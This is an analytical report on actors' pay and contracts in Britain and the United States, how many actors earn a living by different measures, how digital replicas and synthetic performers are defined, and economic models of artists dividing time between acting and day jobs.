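# Actors' Earnings and the Effect of Automated Performance on Access to Creative Careers

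## How actors are hired and paid

Few actors, whether on stage, on screen or in voice work, hold a permanent post. Most take short jobs, which might last a day or six weeks, and look for the next part while they work. They often keep a day job outside performing to support themselves. Equity (2026), the British performers' union, surveyed more than 2,100 of its members, including dancers, directors and stage managers, and found that 62% had to work outside the industry to pay their bills.

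Software can now do some of actors' work, either by copying a real performer or by generating one who never existed. Whether that helps or hurts an actor depends a good deal on where their jobs and income come from.

The clearest figures on fees are American, because the studios and the actors' union publish minimum rates. The fullest evidence on contracts is British. For *UK Audiovisual Performers (2024)*, Ehlinger, Thomas and colleagues surveyed members of BECS, a body that collects certain payments for performers when others reuse their recorded work. Of the members they emailed, 2,469 (about 12%) responded. The researchers focus on primary-occupation performers, who spend at least half their working time performing.

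### One screen job

Take a small speaking part in an hour-long American television drama, with one day of filming.

A casting director, who finds candidates for the producer, sends out a notice describing the part. Most replies come through agents, who put clients forward and take a percentage of their earnings. Actors can find some jobs without an agent, but they usually go through one. In the Glasgow survey, 86% of performers whose primary occupation was performing had had an agent in the previous five years.

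The notice also gives the part's level, which determines the minimum pay. The *2026-30 SAG-AFTRA Agreement Wage Tables* (2026), from the American studios' bargaining body, the AMPTP, list a minimum of $1,283 for a day's acting from July 2026. A "major role" in an hour-long network drama, which typically carries guest-star billing, pays at least $11,290 per episode. So it matters that the 2026 studio contract stops producers from advertising the same part as a guest star in Los Angeles and a co-star in Atlanta, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026).

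Next comes the audition, now very often a self-tape. The actor learns the scene, films it at home while somebody off camera reads the other lines, and sends in the file. In Britain, the Casting Directors' Guild's *Code of Best Practice for Self-Tape & Zoom Auditions for Scripted Drama*, which Equity and two agents' associations also signed, asks casting directors to aim for at least four days' notice, send no more than six pages, and request no more than two versions of a scene. The code is voluntary and carries no penalty. An offer that Equity put to its members in November 2026 would make part of it enforceable against film and television producers. *Equity secures AI protections for performers* (Creamer, 2026) reports that casting directors would have to give 72 hours' notice and send no more than six pages. That is a day less notice than the code recommends for a six-page scene.

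For larger television parts, American producers must now make a good-faith attempt to offer a live video audition to any actor who would rather not self-tape. The requirement does not cover the one-day player in this example.

Actors ordinarily receive no fee for learning and filming an audition scene, so an actor who doesn't get the part earns nothing for that work.

When an actor wins a part, the agent may try to improve the contract. More than half of the primary-occupation performers (56%) had tried to change a contract's terms in the previous five years, in person or through an agent, and 89% of those who tried gained something. Most bargained over the initial fee (81%), and far fewer over later payments (19%). About 60% had little confidence that they understood the fee structure and the rights they were granting, and 71% had signed without legal or professional advice.

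Our actor gets the $1,283 for the day on set, or more if the agent negotiates a higher rate. A full week would pay at least $4,456, about three and a half times the day rate. Pay also depends on the production's budget. A film that qualifies for the union's "ultra low budget" terms can pay $257 for the same day, according to SAGindie's *SAG-AFTRA TV/Theatrical Contract Updates (2026)* (2026).

### Residuals and buy-outs

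The day fee covers only the first showing. A residual is a further payment to the performer when the producer shows the recording again or sells it on. As SAG-AFTRA's *What is a residual?* explains, a network programme starts to earn residuals with its second broadcast in the United States or Canada, or when it moves to another channel or a streaming service. A cinema film starts to earn them once it leaves cinemas for disc, television or streaming. For a programme made for streaming, the starting point depends on the budget and the contract, and may come only after a long initial run. Some residuals are a share of what the distributor takes in, and others are a percentage of the actor's original pay or of the union rate.

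To earn residuals, a performer needs a principal contract, and some of their image or voice has to remain in the finished version. If the editor cuts the scene, or the show airs once and nobody buys it, the actor keeps the $1,283 but has no claim to later payments. Background actors, who fill the street or the restaurant behind the leads, get no residuals unless the producer upgrades them to a principal part, according to SAG-AFTRA.

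A buy-out is a single fee that covers later uses, in place of separate payments for them. The filming day is the same, and the actor may prefer a buy-out because the money is certain and most programmes don't run for ever. But if the show becomes a hit, the producer keeps the extra income.

It is hard to tell how common buy-outs have become. The British survey asked primary-occupation performers whether buy-outs were becoming more common, and 96% of those who answered said yes, but this was a yes-or-no question about their impressions. Their reports of their own contracts outside Equity's terms were more mixed, with a quarter saying that nearly all were buy-outs and 42% saying that hardly any were. There is firmer evidence on where repeat payments come from. Two-thirds (67%) had received some from television abroad and half from ordinary British broadcasts, compared with 25% from subscription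 streaming services. Because the payment system developed around reruns, it pays less reliably as viewers stop watching them.

### The other kinds of work

Screen drama matters most to actors' income. When asked which kinds of work counted most towards their income, 1,118 people whose primary occupation was performing chose scripted productions, 879 theatre, 733 audio, 698 cinema films, 529 television adverts and 321 video games. Those who ticked "other" mostly wrote in corporate role play, in which actors play out situations for training workshops, and interactive shows such as murder mysteries.

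A stage actor typically gets a weekly wage that stops when the run ends, whereas an actor in an advert can also be paid for its use. SAG-AFTRA's (2025) rates for commercials to March 2026 set a session fee for making the advert, then use fees that depend on the medium and on how long the advert runs. An advertiser that also shows it in Britain pays three more session fees, and showing it in Japan adds one more. A morning's work on an advert that runs widely can therefore pay more than weeks in a play, which partly explains why actors audition for adverts.

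Acting has no official entry route, and some people never do entry-level work. But the jobs open to actors with little experience tend to be low-paid: background work at $231 a day, ultra-low-budget films, small adverts, role play and, recently, microdramas. Microdramas are serials made for phones, with episodes of about two minutes or less. The Vertibase (2026) describes the American union's agreement for them, under which the cast receives no residuals for online use of programmes that cost less than $25,000 a minute. Experienced actors do all these kinds of work too, and many do role play for years because it pays, but beginners would have the fewest alternatives if the work disappeared.

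### What unions do

SAG-AFTRA in the United States and Equity in Britain negotiate minimum rates with producers. Stars' agents negotiate fees far above the minimum, but other actors are often paid only the minimum. The current American contract with the studios runs from July 2026 to June 2030 and raises most minimums by 3% a year. About 19% of eligible members voted on it, and over 90% of the votes were in favour (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Equity's three-year offer would raise rates by 24% on the biggest films and 9% in television.

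In the United States, actors can also get health insurance through their union if they earn enough. In 2023 a SAG-AFTRA member had to earn $26,000 a year to qualify for the union's plan, according to KFF Health News' *Hollywood's A-List Health Insurance Is Jeopardized by the Labor Strikes*. Earning that much would take 21 days of filming at the 2026 day rate, or 102 days at the ultra-low-budget rate. Residuals count towards the total, so an actor can lose cover because an old show is no longer rerun. Some members work for years and never qualify. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026) lists a 1% annual rise in the threshold among the terms of the new deal.

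All of this applies only where a producer has agreed to union terms. Among British primary-occupation performers, 60% said fewer than a tenth of their film and scripted television contracts were non-Equity, and about 5% said nearly all were. I think these figures reflect the established end of the profession, because performers can join BECS only if they have a recorded or broadcast performance, or a reasonable expectation of one. Protection is weaker elsewhere. According to ArtsProfessional, auditions for British adverts tend to be less regulated than other castings, and the terms can be worse. When a major American studio makes a microdrama, actors' rates are negotiable and many of the usual contract terms don't apply.

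### Digital replicas and synthetic performers

Automated performance means a performance that software produces wholly or partly. It comes in two forms, and contracts treat them very differently.

A digital replica is a software copy of a real, identifiable performer's face, body or voice. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) distinguishes replicas that a producer makes for a particular job, for example by scanning the actor, from those that come from elsewhere, such as one the actor already owns. A producer can now build a replica from the film's ordinary footage without scanning the actor, and under the 2026 contract such a copy explicitly still counts as a digital replica.

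A synthetic performer is a generated character that is not a copy of any particular person. Under the American studio contract, generative AI must have created the character, for a role in which the producer has hired no human. The character must give, and be intended to give, the clear impression of being a real performer. It must not be recognisable as anybody in particular or be voiced by a human. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Synthetic Performer* (2024) explains that a generated face with a live actor's voice is therefore not a synthetic performer, and that a generated face resembling an actual performer is a digital replica. There are also hybrid cases. If someone types an actor's name and "nose" into an image generator and the resulting character has a recognisable version of that nose, the producer needs the actor's consent.

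Producers can ask a replica's owner for permission and pay them, but for a synthetic performer they have no one to negotiate with except, sometimes, a union.

Voice software can learn a speaker's voice from recordings and then read any script in it. Other software dubs a performance into a new language, or changes what an actor appears to say so that the crew need not reshoot the scene. A digital double can put one person in many places in a crowd, or let a famous actor appear in a project without being there. Video generators produce a whole scene, including the people, from a written description. In negotiations for video-game performers, the *IMA Comparison Chart* (2025) gave the video generators Sora and Veo and the voice company ElevenLabs as examples of generative AI, but not older software that does fixed jobs such as character animation. Queen Mary University of London has mapped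 these uses against performers' jobs, including audiobook narration and corporate training, where a simulation can replace the role player. The map shows possible uses and does not measure how much work performers have already lost. In early 2024, 19% of the British primary-occupation performers said that producers had asked them for images or audio to make a replica.

### Three meanings of access

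People who argue about whether technology "opens up" acting often mean different things by access. They may mean getting hired, earning a living, or having an actor's own work reach an audience. An actor's own work is what they choose to perform or make for what it expresses, whether or not they are paid. A technology can increase one kind of access while reducing another.

Self-tapes have already widened access to acting work, especially for actors who live far from London or Los Angeles. According to Backstage, a casting director can now look through a hundred tapes where a room once allowed for 15 live auditions. The casting directors' own code says tapes give a chance to actors who might otherwise have gone unseen or who find it hard to attend in person. But there is still only one part, so if every candidate had an equal chance, the odds would fall from one in 15 to one in a hundred,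 and the number of unsuccessful candidates who prepared a scene unpaid would rise from 14 to 99.

Automated dubbing could also affect the three differently. An actor's film might reach viewers in a dozen more countries, in something close to the actor's own voice, while the people who used to record the foreign versions lose that work. With cheap video generation, an unknown actor might finish a film that no producer would have funded and find an audience for it, but earn nothing from it.

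The question is whether, as software does more of the performing, more people get acting jobs, more of them can live on what those jobs pay, and more of the work they wanted to make gets seen.

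## How many actors earn a living from acting

Published estimates of the share of actors who earn a living from acting range from 2% to about half. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted as actors, which income they included, and how much they considered enough to live on.

Official statistics don't establish how many actors earn a living from acting. British figures on creative workers' pay rely on PAYE, the system through which employers deduct tax from wages, so they leave out self-employed earnings, as Ehlinger and colleagues point out in their Glasgow survey. British actors are usually self-employed.

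The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports actors' pay by the hour. In California in 2022, it was $27.73, according to TooFab's *SAG-AFTRA has 160,000 members, most of whom are not wealthy* (2023). Someone who worked full time all year at that rate would make about $57,700. But the bureau also notes that actors are often day workers, and one who worked 40 eight-hour days in a year would make less than $9,000.

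In an article on the American site Portside, the union's executive director puts actors' median salary at $46,960 in 2021, while a charity director says 80% of the union's members make less than $26,000. These figures can't both be true of the same people, because half of any group earns at least the median. The larger figure is probably an hourly rate of $22.58 multiplied up to a full working year, rather than what actors earned that year.

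### The Glasgow survey

The researchers emailed BECS members on 29 February 2024 and closed the survey a month later. BECS had 32,000 members, of whom 20,672 received the email and 2,469 replied. Because BECS is for performers with recorded or broadcast work, the survey misses most people who have worked only on stage and many who are just starting out. It also misses members whose agents or accountants handle their email, and some of these members are probably among the best paid.

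The researchers compared the BECS payments that respondents reported with BECS's own records, and the two matched. This is good evidence that the respondents resemble other BECS members, but it doesn't show how they compare with actors outside BECS.

The respondents were also older than the British labour force, a third of which is 50 or over. Among those whose primary occupation was performing, 57% were 55 or over. Only one was under 25. This affects the results because median income from performing falls with age, from £27,500 at 25 to 34 to £17,500 at 55 to 64 and £7,500 at 75 to 84. Some of the older respondents had partly or wholly retired.

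Respondents chose a range for their pre-tax income in the 2022/23 tax year, and the researchers used the midpoint of each range. Separate questions covered income from performing, income from all work, and total household income.

The median income from performing was £17,500 among the 1,201 primary-occupation performers who answered. The survey seems to have recorded incomes at this level in ranges £5,000 wide, so the middle earner made somewhere between £15,000 and £20,000. Two groups with the same reported median could therefore have actual medians a few thousand pounds apart, which matters when the survey compares men with women, or people from richer and poorer families.

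The mean for the 1,201 performers was £42,574, 2.4 times the median, because high earners raise the mean. One person earning £5 million, the bottom of the survey's top range, would add about £4,200 to the mean and hardly change the median. About two-thirds of primary-occupation performers made less than £34,963 even with their other work included, so the mean is well above what most of them live on.

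The Gini coefficient measures how unequal incomes are, from 0, where everybody gets the same, to 1, where one person gets everything. To calculate it, a researcher ranks people from poorest to richest and plots the share of all income that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. Unequal incomes give a curve that falls below the straight diagonal line that equal incomes would give. The Gini is the area between the line and the curve, divided by the whole area under the line.

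The Gini coefficient for primary-occupation performers' performing income was 0.68. It would be the same if 16% of performers shared 84% of the money equally and everyone else shared the remaining 16% equally. The expected gap in performing income between two performers picked at random is twice the Gini times the mean, or about £57,900.

Ehlinger and colleagues compare the 0.68 with 0.37 for British workers. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since the British figure uses one week's pay for people with jobs. The performers' annual incomes reflect the weeks when they earned nothing, which would widen the spread even if actors' weekly pay varied no more than anybody else's.

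The share of performers who earn a living depends on the income threshold used. The researchers report that 50.24% of primary-occupation performers earned less than £23,795 from all their work in 2022/23. That threshold is a year's pay for 40 hours a week at £11.44 an hour, the minimum wage from April 2024. At the 2022/23 adult rate of £9.50, the same hours paid £19,760. The performers' median income from all work, £22,500, was above that amount, but their median from performing alone was below it, so at most about half made a full-time minimum wage from performing.

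The chief executive of BECS, which paid for the research and campaigns for new payment rights, writes in *Report on Actors' Earnings Survey 2024* (2024) that the vast majority of actors earn well below the minimum wage. The medians support a weaker claim, that about half of people who mainly perform, and more than half of the whole sample, earn less than the minimum wage. Median income from performing was £12,500 for the whole sample and £22,500 for the 675 people who spent all their working time performing and answered the question. The mean for that second group was £57,179.

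The £5,000 difference between the medians of £17,500 and £22,500 does not measure a typical performer's income from other work, because the person in the middle of one ranking is rarely in the middle of the other. Many performers had no other work, while others did a good deal of it. Among those whose primary occupation was performing, 45% did non-creative work when they were not performing.

Income also varied with the kind of work performers relied on most. The median was £22,500 for those who relied mainly on scripted productions or audio work, £17,500 for theatre and £12,500 for television adverts. A single advert can pay very well, but apparently few people who depend on adverts get enough of them.

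### The Actors' Trust average

In March 2026 the charity Actors' Trust published results from 3,700 British actors and stage managers. The actors' average income was £17,000 a year, and the stage managers' was £25,000, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2026). The actors' figure includes second jobs, so it should be compared with Glasgow's £22,500 from all work rather than its £17,500 from performing alone.

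Press accounts call the £17,000 an average without saying which kind. It is probably a median, because the charity compares it with an "average" full-time salary of £37,430, which is the Office for National Statistics' median for 2024. In the Glasgow results, the mean income from all work was £47,769 across the full sample, so a mean of £17,000 would also be hard to explain unless the charity's sample had almost no high earners.

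The gap between £17,000 and £22,500 could be smaller than it looks, since the median Glasgow respondent earned somewhere between £20,000 and £25,000. The Trust's figure is still lower, even though it is three years more recent and wages rose in that time. The most likely explanation is that the two surveys reached different people. The Trust surveyed people across stage, sound and screen, and did not require them to have a recorded performance. It also gives grants to actors in difficulty, and people who have needed help may be more likely to know the charity and fill in its survey.

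Theatre News' *A loneliness epidemic Actors Trust report reveals crisis behind the scenes* reports that 81% of actors have to take non-acting work, whereas half of the full Glasgow sample did non-creative work. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it also suggests that the Trust reached more people on the edge of the profession.

The actors' average income was £17,000, including second jobs. If that average is a median, more than half earned less than the £22,000 that the charity uses as a full-time National Living Wage. Fewer would have reached £22,000 from acting alone, but the average doesn't show how many. The evidence of financial strain is clearer, as 73% had few or no savings and 69% struggled with everyday costs.

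The nearest figure for stage actors covers all theatre freelancers, including designers and technicians. Wood (2025), in *Major report highlights concerns around freelancer pay in theatre industry*, reports that 44% earned less than the National Living Wage, up from 34% a year earlier. The rise may partly reflect a change in who replied. In the same survey, 32% said that more than half of their working hours were unpaid, which annual income doesn't capture.

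### Health cover as a yardstick in the United States

The share of SAG-AFTRA members who earn enough to qualify for the union's health insurance is a rough measure of how many have a fairly steady union income. To qualify for 2026, an actor needs $28,090 in covered earnings over four consecutive quarters, according to SAG-AFTRA Health Plan's *Earned Eligibility*. Covered earnings are wages from union work on which the employer must contribute to the plan, so income from non-union acting and day jobs doesn't count.

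At the minimum day rate of $1,283, an actor would reach that amount in 22 days of filming, or in 110 days at the ultra-low-budget rate. Seven weeks at the minimum weekly rate or three guest-star parts in hour-long network dramas would also be enough. Any residuals would reduce the work needed.

Actors can also qualify by accumulating 108 "Eligibility Days". Inquisitr's *SAG-AFTRA board creates universal healthcare task force* (2026) describes these as workdays, but the plan calculates them by dividing an actor's session pay by the minimum daily rate in the relevant contract. At the $1,283 rate, 108 Eligibility Days require $138,564 of session pay, nearly five times the ordinary threshold. This route helps only on contracts with a daily minimum below about $260. An actor on ultra-low-budget films would qualify with $27,756, which is $334 below the ordinary threshold. If the plan uses the background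 rate of $231 for background actors, they would need 108 days instead of 122.

In 2017, SAG-AFTRA offered basic health coverage to actors earning at least $17,000 a year and better coverage to those earning at least $33,000. A later version of the SAG-AFTRA Health Plan had a single threshold of $25,950 or 100 days of work. An actor who earned $20,000 a year throughout and worked fewer than 100 days a year would have qualified under the first arrangement but lost coverage under the second.

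The threshold will now rise by 3% a year, to $31,616 in 2030. TheWrap's summary of the studio contract gave the annual rise as 1%, but the plan's own schedule is more reliable. Minimum rates are due to rise at the same pace as the threshold, so an actor should still need about 22 days of work at the minimum rate to reach it.

### Where the 14% figure comes from

The claim that about 14% of the union's members qualify originated with union officials during the 2023 actors' strike. In July, Michael Gaston, a member of the negotiating committee, said that 87% fell short of the $26,470 threshold, according to Mother Jones' *The Everyday Workers of Hollywood's Historic Double Strike Need You to Know* (2023). The television station KEYT quoted Shaan Sharma, an actor on the union's board, as saying that 12.7% qualified.

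On 8 August the union's president, Fran Drescher, told an interviewer that 86% of members could not reach the threshold, which leaves 14% (Rev transcript, *SAG-AFTRA President Shares What 86% of Actors on Strike are Really Paid*). Rolling Stone India also attributed the 14% to the union. These figures probably all come from the same internal count. None of the officials gave a headcount, but 12.7% of the union's 160,000 members at the time would be about 20,300 people.

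The share had looked higher three years earlier, when the World Socialist Web Site (2020) reported that the plan had 33,000 participants, about 20% of the membership. The trustees were tightening the rules at the time, and the union expected 3,300 participants to lose their cover as a result. The participants also included older members, such as one with 60 years in the union who no longer earned as much as he used to. At least part of the fall from 20% to about 13% therefore came from the tighter rules.

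There is no equally precise figure for 2026. When the union's current president, Sean Astin, announced a task force on universal healthcare in November, he said only that "a substantial majority" of members do not qualify, according to Inquisitr. *Hollywood Actors Losing Health Insurance Make Desperate Public Pleas* (Hudson, 2026) repeats a Variety estimate that about 90% of actors have no cover through the plan. The estimate is second-hand, and the article also misstates the 2030 threshold by about $900. If accurate, the estimate would mean a small decline in coverage since 2023, but "about 90%" could easily be a rounded 87%.

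Work seems to be scarcer. Fuster (2026), in *Sean Astin Responds to SAG Actors' Outcry Over Health Insurance*, describes many members struggling to pay their dues and qualify for health insurance as job opportunities decline. Hudson mentions one actor, Jack Haven, who was $4,000 short of the 2027 threshold, a gap that four days' work at the minimum rate would have covered.

The percentage also depends on how many inactive people hold a union card. Members who pay dues but did no acting in a given year still count in the total, as do the union's broadcasters. If half the members had done no union work in 2023, the 12.7% who qualified would be about 25% of those who had. The union has reportedly removed thousands of members who were at least 18 months behind on their dues (The A.V. Club, *SAG-AFTRA reportedly drops thousands of entertainers*). Removing 10,000 people who earned too little to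 qualify would raise the share from 12.7% to 13.5%, even if no one's earnings rose.

The plan's earnings threshold is also low for a living income. A full-time job at California's 2026 minimum wage of $16.90 an hour pays $35,152 a year, about $7,000 more than the threshold. Some people who qualify must still need a day job, particularly in Los Angeles. But the count excludes actors who make a reasonable living from non-union work.

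### Careers counted in credits

*Quantifying and predicting success in show business* (Williams, Lacasa and Latora, 2019), the largest study of actors' careers, measures acting credits rather than earnings. It uses the records of 1,512,472 men and 896,029 women on IMDb, the online film and television database, as of January 2016, with the earliest dating from 1888. It counts each person's acting credits by year and measures a career from the first year with a credit to the last. One example career lasted 23 years, with 17 credits spread over 12 of those years.

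About 69% of the men and 68% of the women had credits in only one year. The researchers counted every credited part, whatever its pay, size or screen time, so these figures don't show that two-thirds of professional actors give up or fail within a year. Someone whose only credit is a line in a friend's film counts as having a one-year career, as does someone who got a first credit in 2015 and has worked ever since. Williams and Lacasa acknowledge in a popular account of their study, *Silver screen or starving predicting success in showbiz*, that it also leaves out theatre. A stage actor with 30 years of steady work and one television part would therefore also count as having a one-year career.

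The study is more useful on how unevenly work is spread. The number of people with a given number of credits falls roughly with the square of that number, so about one person has ten credits for every hundred who have one. The researchers suggest that credits lead to more credits, because producers prefer to hire actors whom audiences already know. If so, early luck could grow into a large advantage. This explanation is plausible, but other processes can produce the same pattern, and the researchers had no measure of acting ability to test as an alternative explanation.

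For careers of at least ten years, they also shuffled the years between the first and the last at random and compared the result with the real sequence. Years with work clustered more than chance would produce, and so did years without work. If pay follows credits even loosely, an actor's bad years tend to come together, which is harder to survive on savings than the same number of bad years spread out.

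The researchers picked out, for a different purpose, a group of people with careers of more than 20 years and around five or more credits in their best year. This group is the closest in the data to people with lasting screen careers, and it made up 1% of the men and 0.7% of the women. But it isn't a count of people who made a living from acting, because the lead in a long-running series may get only one credit a year and be very well paid.

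### Where the 2% and 90% figures come from

People often cite two other figures alongside this study, that only 2% of actors make a living from acting and that 90% are out of work. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, for example, reported the 2% as a finding about the period studied, but the researchers had no data on income or unemployment. The published paper gives both figures as background, with a footnote to two press articles and a Spanish survey. An earlier draft by Williams and colleagues contains neither figure.

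*Just one actor in 50 makes more than £20,000 per year* (Clark, 2014) reports on a poll of almost 1,800 British actors about their earnings in 2013, commissioned by the casting website Casting Call Pro. The poll found that 46% had made less than £1,000 from acting, 30% had made between £1,000 and £5,000, and 2% had made more than £20,000. One in five had not had a paid acting job.

The paper counts only the 2% of polled actors who earned over £20,000 as "able to make a living". But a full-time job on the minimum wage paid about £13,000 in 2013. Another 22% of the actors made between £5,000 and £20,000. Some of them must have earned more than £13,000, so the share who made at least a minimum-wage living from acting was higher than 2%, though the poll doesn't show by how much.

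The respondents probably weren't typical either. A casting website mostly reaches people who are looking for work, often without an agent, whereas most of Glasgow's primary-occupation performers had had an agent. The site also had a commercial interest in the subject, and its chief executive used the results to argue that actors needed better access to well-paid jobs. Still, the poll probably gives a fair idea of the large group of people who consider themselves actors but get very little paid work.

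The 90% figure is harder to trace because the paper's footnote covers both figures. The most likely source is a 2012 HuffPost article titled *Unemployment is a lifestyle for actors, and not too many others*. Queen Mary University of London repeated the figure in its press release.

Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it probably describes actors' employment at a given moment rather than over a career. Suppose that 100 actors each work five weeks in a 50-week year, with their work spread evenly across it. On any given day 90 of them are out of acting work, although all 100 act during the year. In the 2013 poll, four in five respondents had found some paid acting work over the year, which is compatible with 90% being out of acting work on a particular day. Official unemployment statistics would give a different figure, because they count an actor with a day job as employed.

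### The measures side by side

The shares below measure different things. The highest is for people who already get some screen work and spend most of their time on it, while the American percentage includes union members who may not have acted at all that year.

| Measure | People counted | Bar for a living | Share who reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehlinger and colleagues, 2022/23 | BECS members who spend at least half their working time performing | £19,760 from performing | At most about half |
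| Ehlinger and colleagues, 2022/23 | All BECS members who answered | £19,760 from performing | Under half |
| Actors' Trust, in Advanced Television, 2026 | British actors in stage, sound and screen work | £22,000 from all work, including day jobs | Under half if the average is a median, and fewer from acting alone |
| Union officials, in KEYT and Rev, 2023 | All SAG-AFTRA members, working or not | $26,470 from union work | 13% to 14% |
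| Casting Call Pro, in Clark, 2013 | Almost 1,800 British actors | £20,000 from acting | 2% |
| Williams and colleagues, to 2016 | 2.4 million people with a screen credit | None, as the study has no income data | Unknown |

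## Why paid work and self-expression come apart

Many British performers carry on into their fifties and beyond while earning less than the minimum wage from performing. Adam Smith explained a similar pattern in 1776 by arguing that pleasant work attracts more people than it can support, and that competition between them keeps pay low. His example was hunting, but Rengers (2002), in *Economic Lives of Artists*, thinks he might well have chosen artists if he were writing now.

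Economists use the term compensating differential when a worker accepts lower pay because the job offers something else, such as interest, status or company. Adam Smith believed that actors and opera singers earned a great deal because the public thought it shameful to perform for money, so only high pay would persuade anyone to do it. He expected that pay to fall if the prejudice ever disappeared. It did disappear, and most actors now earn little, although the stars earn far more than any performer of his day.

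A compensating differential can explain why someone would act for £8 an hour when a day job pays £13, but not how that person divides the year between the two, or why an actor who can get adverts would rather do an unpaid play.

### The work-preference model

In 1994 David Throsby, an economist at Macquarie University in Sydney, published a model of how artists divide their time, which Rengers and Madden explain and test in *Living Art*. Unlike the textbook worker, who chooses between leisure and earning money, Throsby's artists divide a fixed number of working hours between art and a day job that pays better. They enjoy art for its own sake, so they get satisfaction both from the hours they spend on it and from what their money buys.

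For an actor, the model has three parts:

- Satisfaction: U = U(A, x), which rises with A, the hours of acting, and with x, the goods and services the actor buys.
- Time: A + D = T, where D is the hours in the day job and T is all the actor's working hours.
- Income: aA + dD = M, where a and d are the hourly pay from acting and from the day job, and M is the cost of the goods and services.

Throsby's actor needs a certain minimum to live on. With M set at that minimum, the actor does just enough day-job work to reach it and spends every remaining hour acting. Replacing D with T − A in the income equation and rearranging gives

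A = (dT − M) / (d − a)

The formula divides the money the actor would have left over after a year of working only the day job by the pay the actor gives up for each hour of acting. The result is the number of hours of acting the actor can afford.

Suppose an actor works 2,000 hours a year and needs to earn £24,000. A day job pays £13 an hour. Acting pays £20 an hour, but the actor spends three unpaid hours on auditions for every two paid hours, so it averages £8. Working only the day job would bring in £26,000, which is £2,000 more than the actor needs. Each hour moved from the day job to acting, including auditions, lowers earnings by £5, so the actor can spend 400 hours on acting and the other 1,600 in the day job.

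| Illustrative case | Day job, per hour | Acting, per hour | Day-job hours | Acting hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £13 | £8 | 1,600 | 400 |
| Better-paid day job | £16 | £8 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| More unpaid auditions | £13 | £6 | 1,714 | 286 |
| Living costs rise to £25,000 | £13 | £8 | 1,800 | 200 |

In Throsby's model, a better-paid day job leads to more acting. When the day job's pay rises to £16 an hour, each hour of acting costs the actor more than before, at £8 in lost pay. But the raise also brings in an extra £4,800 for the same 1,600 hours of work, enough to cover the lost pay for another 600 hours of acting.

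A fall in acting pay has the opposite effect. At £6 an hour the actor earns £800 less from the original 400 hours, and has to make up the money in the day job. This can happen without any producer reducing a fee. If the actor still gets £20 for each paid hour, but the unpaid work for every two paid hours rises from three hours to about four hours and 40 minutes, average pay falls from £8 to £6.

These large swings depend on the fixed minimum income. Popovic (2009), in *Dynamic Model of Arts Labour Supply*, points out that Throsby's equations allow for any mixture of tastes, but his diagrams show someone who cares only about art once basic needs are covered. An actor who also wants a holiday or a bigger flat might spend part of a raise on those instead of using it all to free up time for acting. With ordinary tastes, a raise discourages acting because each hour of it means giving up more pay,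 but the extra income also makes it easier to act more. Either effect could be larger.

Popovic also objects that Throsby's model ignores the artist's past and future. Experience raises an artist's later earnings, so the value of a job today includes the money and satisfaction it may lead to. An actor might reasonably take a badly paid film part to help get the next one, particularly if producers prefer actors whom audiences already know.

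### What an hour of commercial work buys

Throsby divides work only into art and non-art, which leaves commercial work, such as adverts and corporate role play, somewhere in between. It uses an actor's skills, but actors do it mainly for the money, as they would a day job. It can also pay much more per hour.

Suppose the actor in the example gets 200 hours of corporate role play a year at £30 an hour. That brings in £6,000 and leaves 1,800 hours to earn the other £18,000. By the same formula, the actor now needs 720 hours in the day job and can spend 1,080 on chosen acting work, up from 400. Each hour of role play earns £17 more than an hour in the day job, and each hour of chosen work earns £5 less, so an hour of role play allows 3.4 (17 ÷ 5) more hours of chosen work.

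The effect is smaller when the actor's own work is unpaid, as it often is. Each hour of that work then costs the full £13. The actor could afford 415 hours of unpaid work a year with the role play, compared with 154 without it.

If software took over the 200 hours of role play, this actor would therefore lose much more than 200 hours of performing, even if nobody automated the plays. The numbers are invented, and a better-paid day job would reduce the loss. But in the model, the actor loses more hours of performing than the software takes over whenever the commercial work pays more than the day job.

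### Pleasing the market or oneself

Throsby's model treats all acting as equally satisfying. Cowen and Tabarrok (2000), in *An Economic Theory of Avant-Garde and Popular Art*, let the artist choose what kind of art to make as well as how much. Their artist's satisfaction is

U(c) + V(L, s)

and spending is limited to

c = w₁(s)L + w₂(1 − L) + y

Here c is what the artist spends, L is the share of working time spent on art, and s is how closely the art matches the artist's own taste. Pay for art, w₁, depends on s. The other job pays w₂, and y is money that doesn't come from work, such as a grant or an inheritance.

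Pay can rise at first as artists follow their own taste more closely, because the public may share that taste up to a point. After that, pay falls. An artist who cared only about money would stop where pay is highest. In Cowen and Tabarrok's model, the artist always goes a little further, because at the peak a small step towards personal taste barely lowers pay and still brings some satisfaction.

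The income an artist gives up by following their own taste depends on how many hours they work at it. If an actor's preferred material pays £5 an hour less than the popular kind, 100 hours of it a year costs £500, and 1,000 hours costs £5,000. Cowen and Tabarrok conclude that amateurs can afford to please themselves because they lose much less income by ignoring the market than full-time professionals do. This is a good reason for an actor to earn the rent from work that pleases somebody else and do a smaller amount of work that doesn't need to please anybody.

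Copying raises the stakes. Suppose an actor has written a one-person show. With a hopeful ending it would bring in £20,000, and with the bleak ending the actor prefers it would bring in £15,000. If a filmed version reached ten times as many paying viewers, the figures would be £200,000 and £150,000. The bleak ending now costs £50,000 instead of £5,000, but the actor would also be rich enough to pay for it. Cowen and Tabarrok find that either effect can win. Artists who were already close to popular taste tend to use the extra money to please themselves, and those who were far from it tend to move towards the market. (The tendency of copying to concentrate pay among a few stars is a separate effect.)

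Film is also expensive to make. If the filmed show costs £130,000, the hopeful version leaves £70,000 and the bleak one £20,000. At £160,000 the bleak version loses money. The hopeful ending still brings in £50,000 more, but the actor has less left over and so needs that money more.

Cowen and Tabarrok prove only that production costs work like a negative grant. They make the artist poorer, and a poorer artist gives up some personal taste for money. The paper also argues informally that investors get none of the artist's satisfaction from the work and want a return. An artist whose labour is half the cost of a project can offer to work for less in exchange for control, but if that labour is 1% of the cost, even working for nothing won't change the investors' minds. Cowen and Tabarrok quote the actor Mel Gibson saying "I have people to answer to" about a director who had refused to change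 some scenes in a film Gibson was producing.

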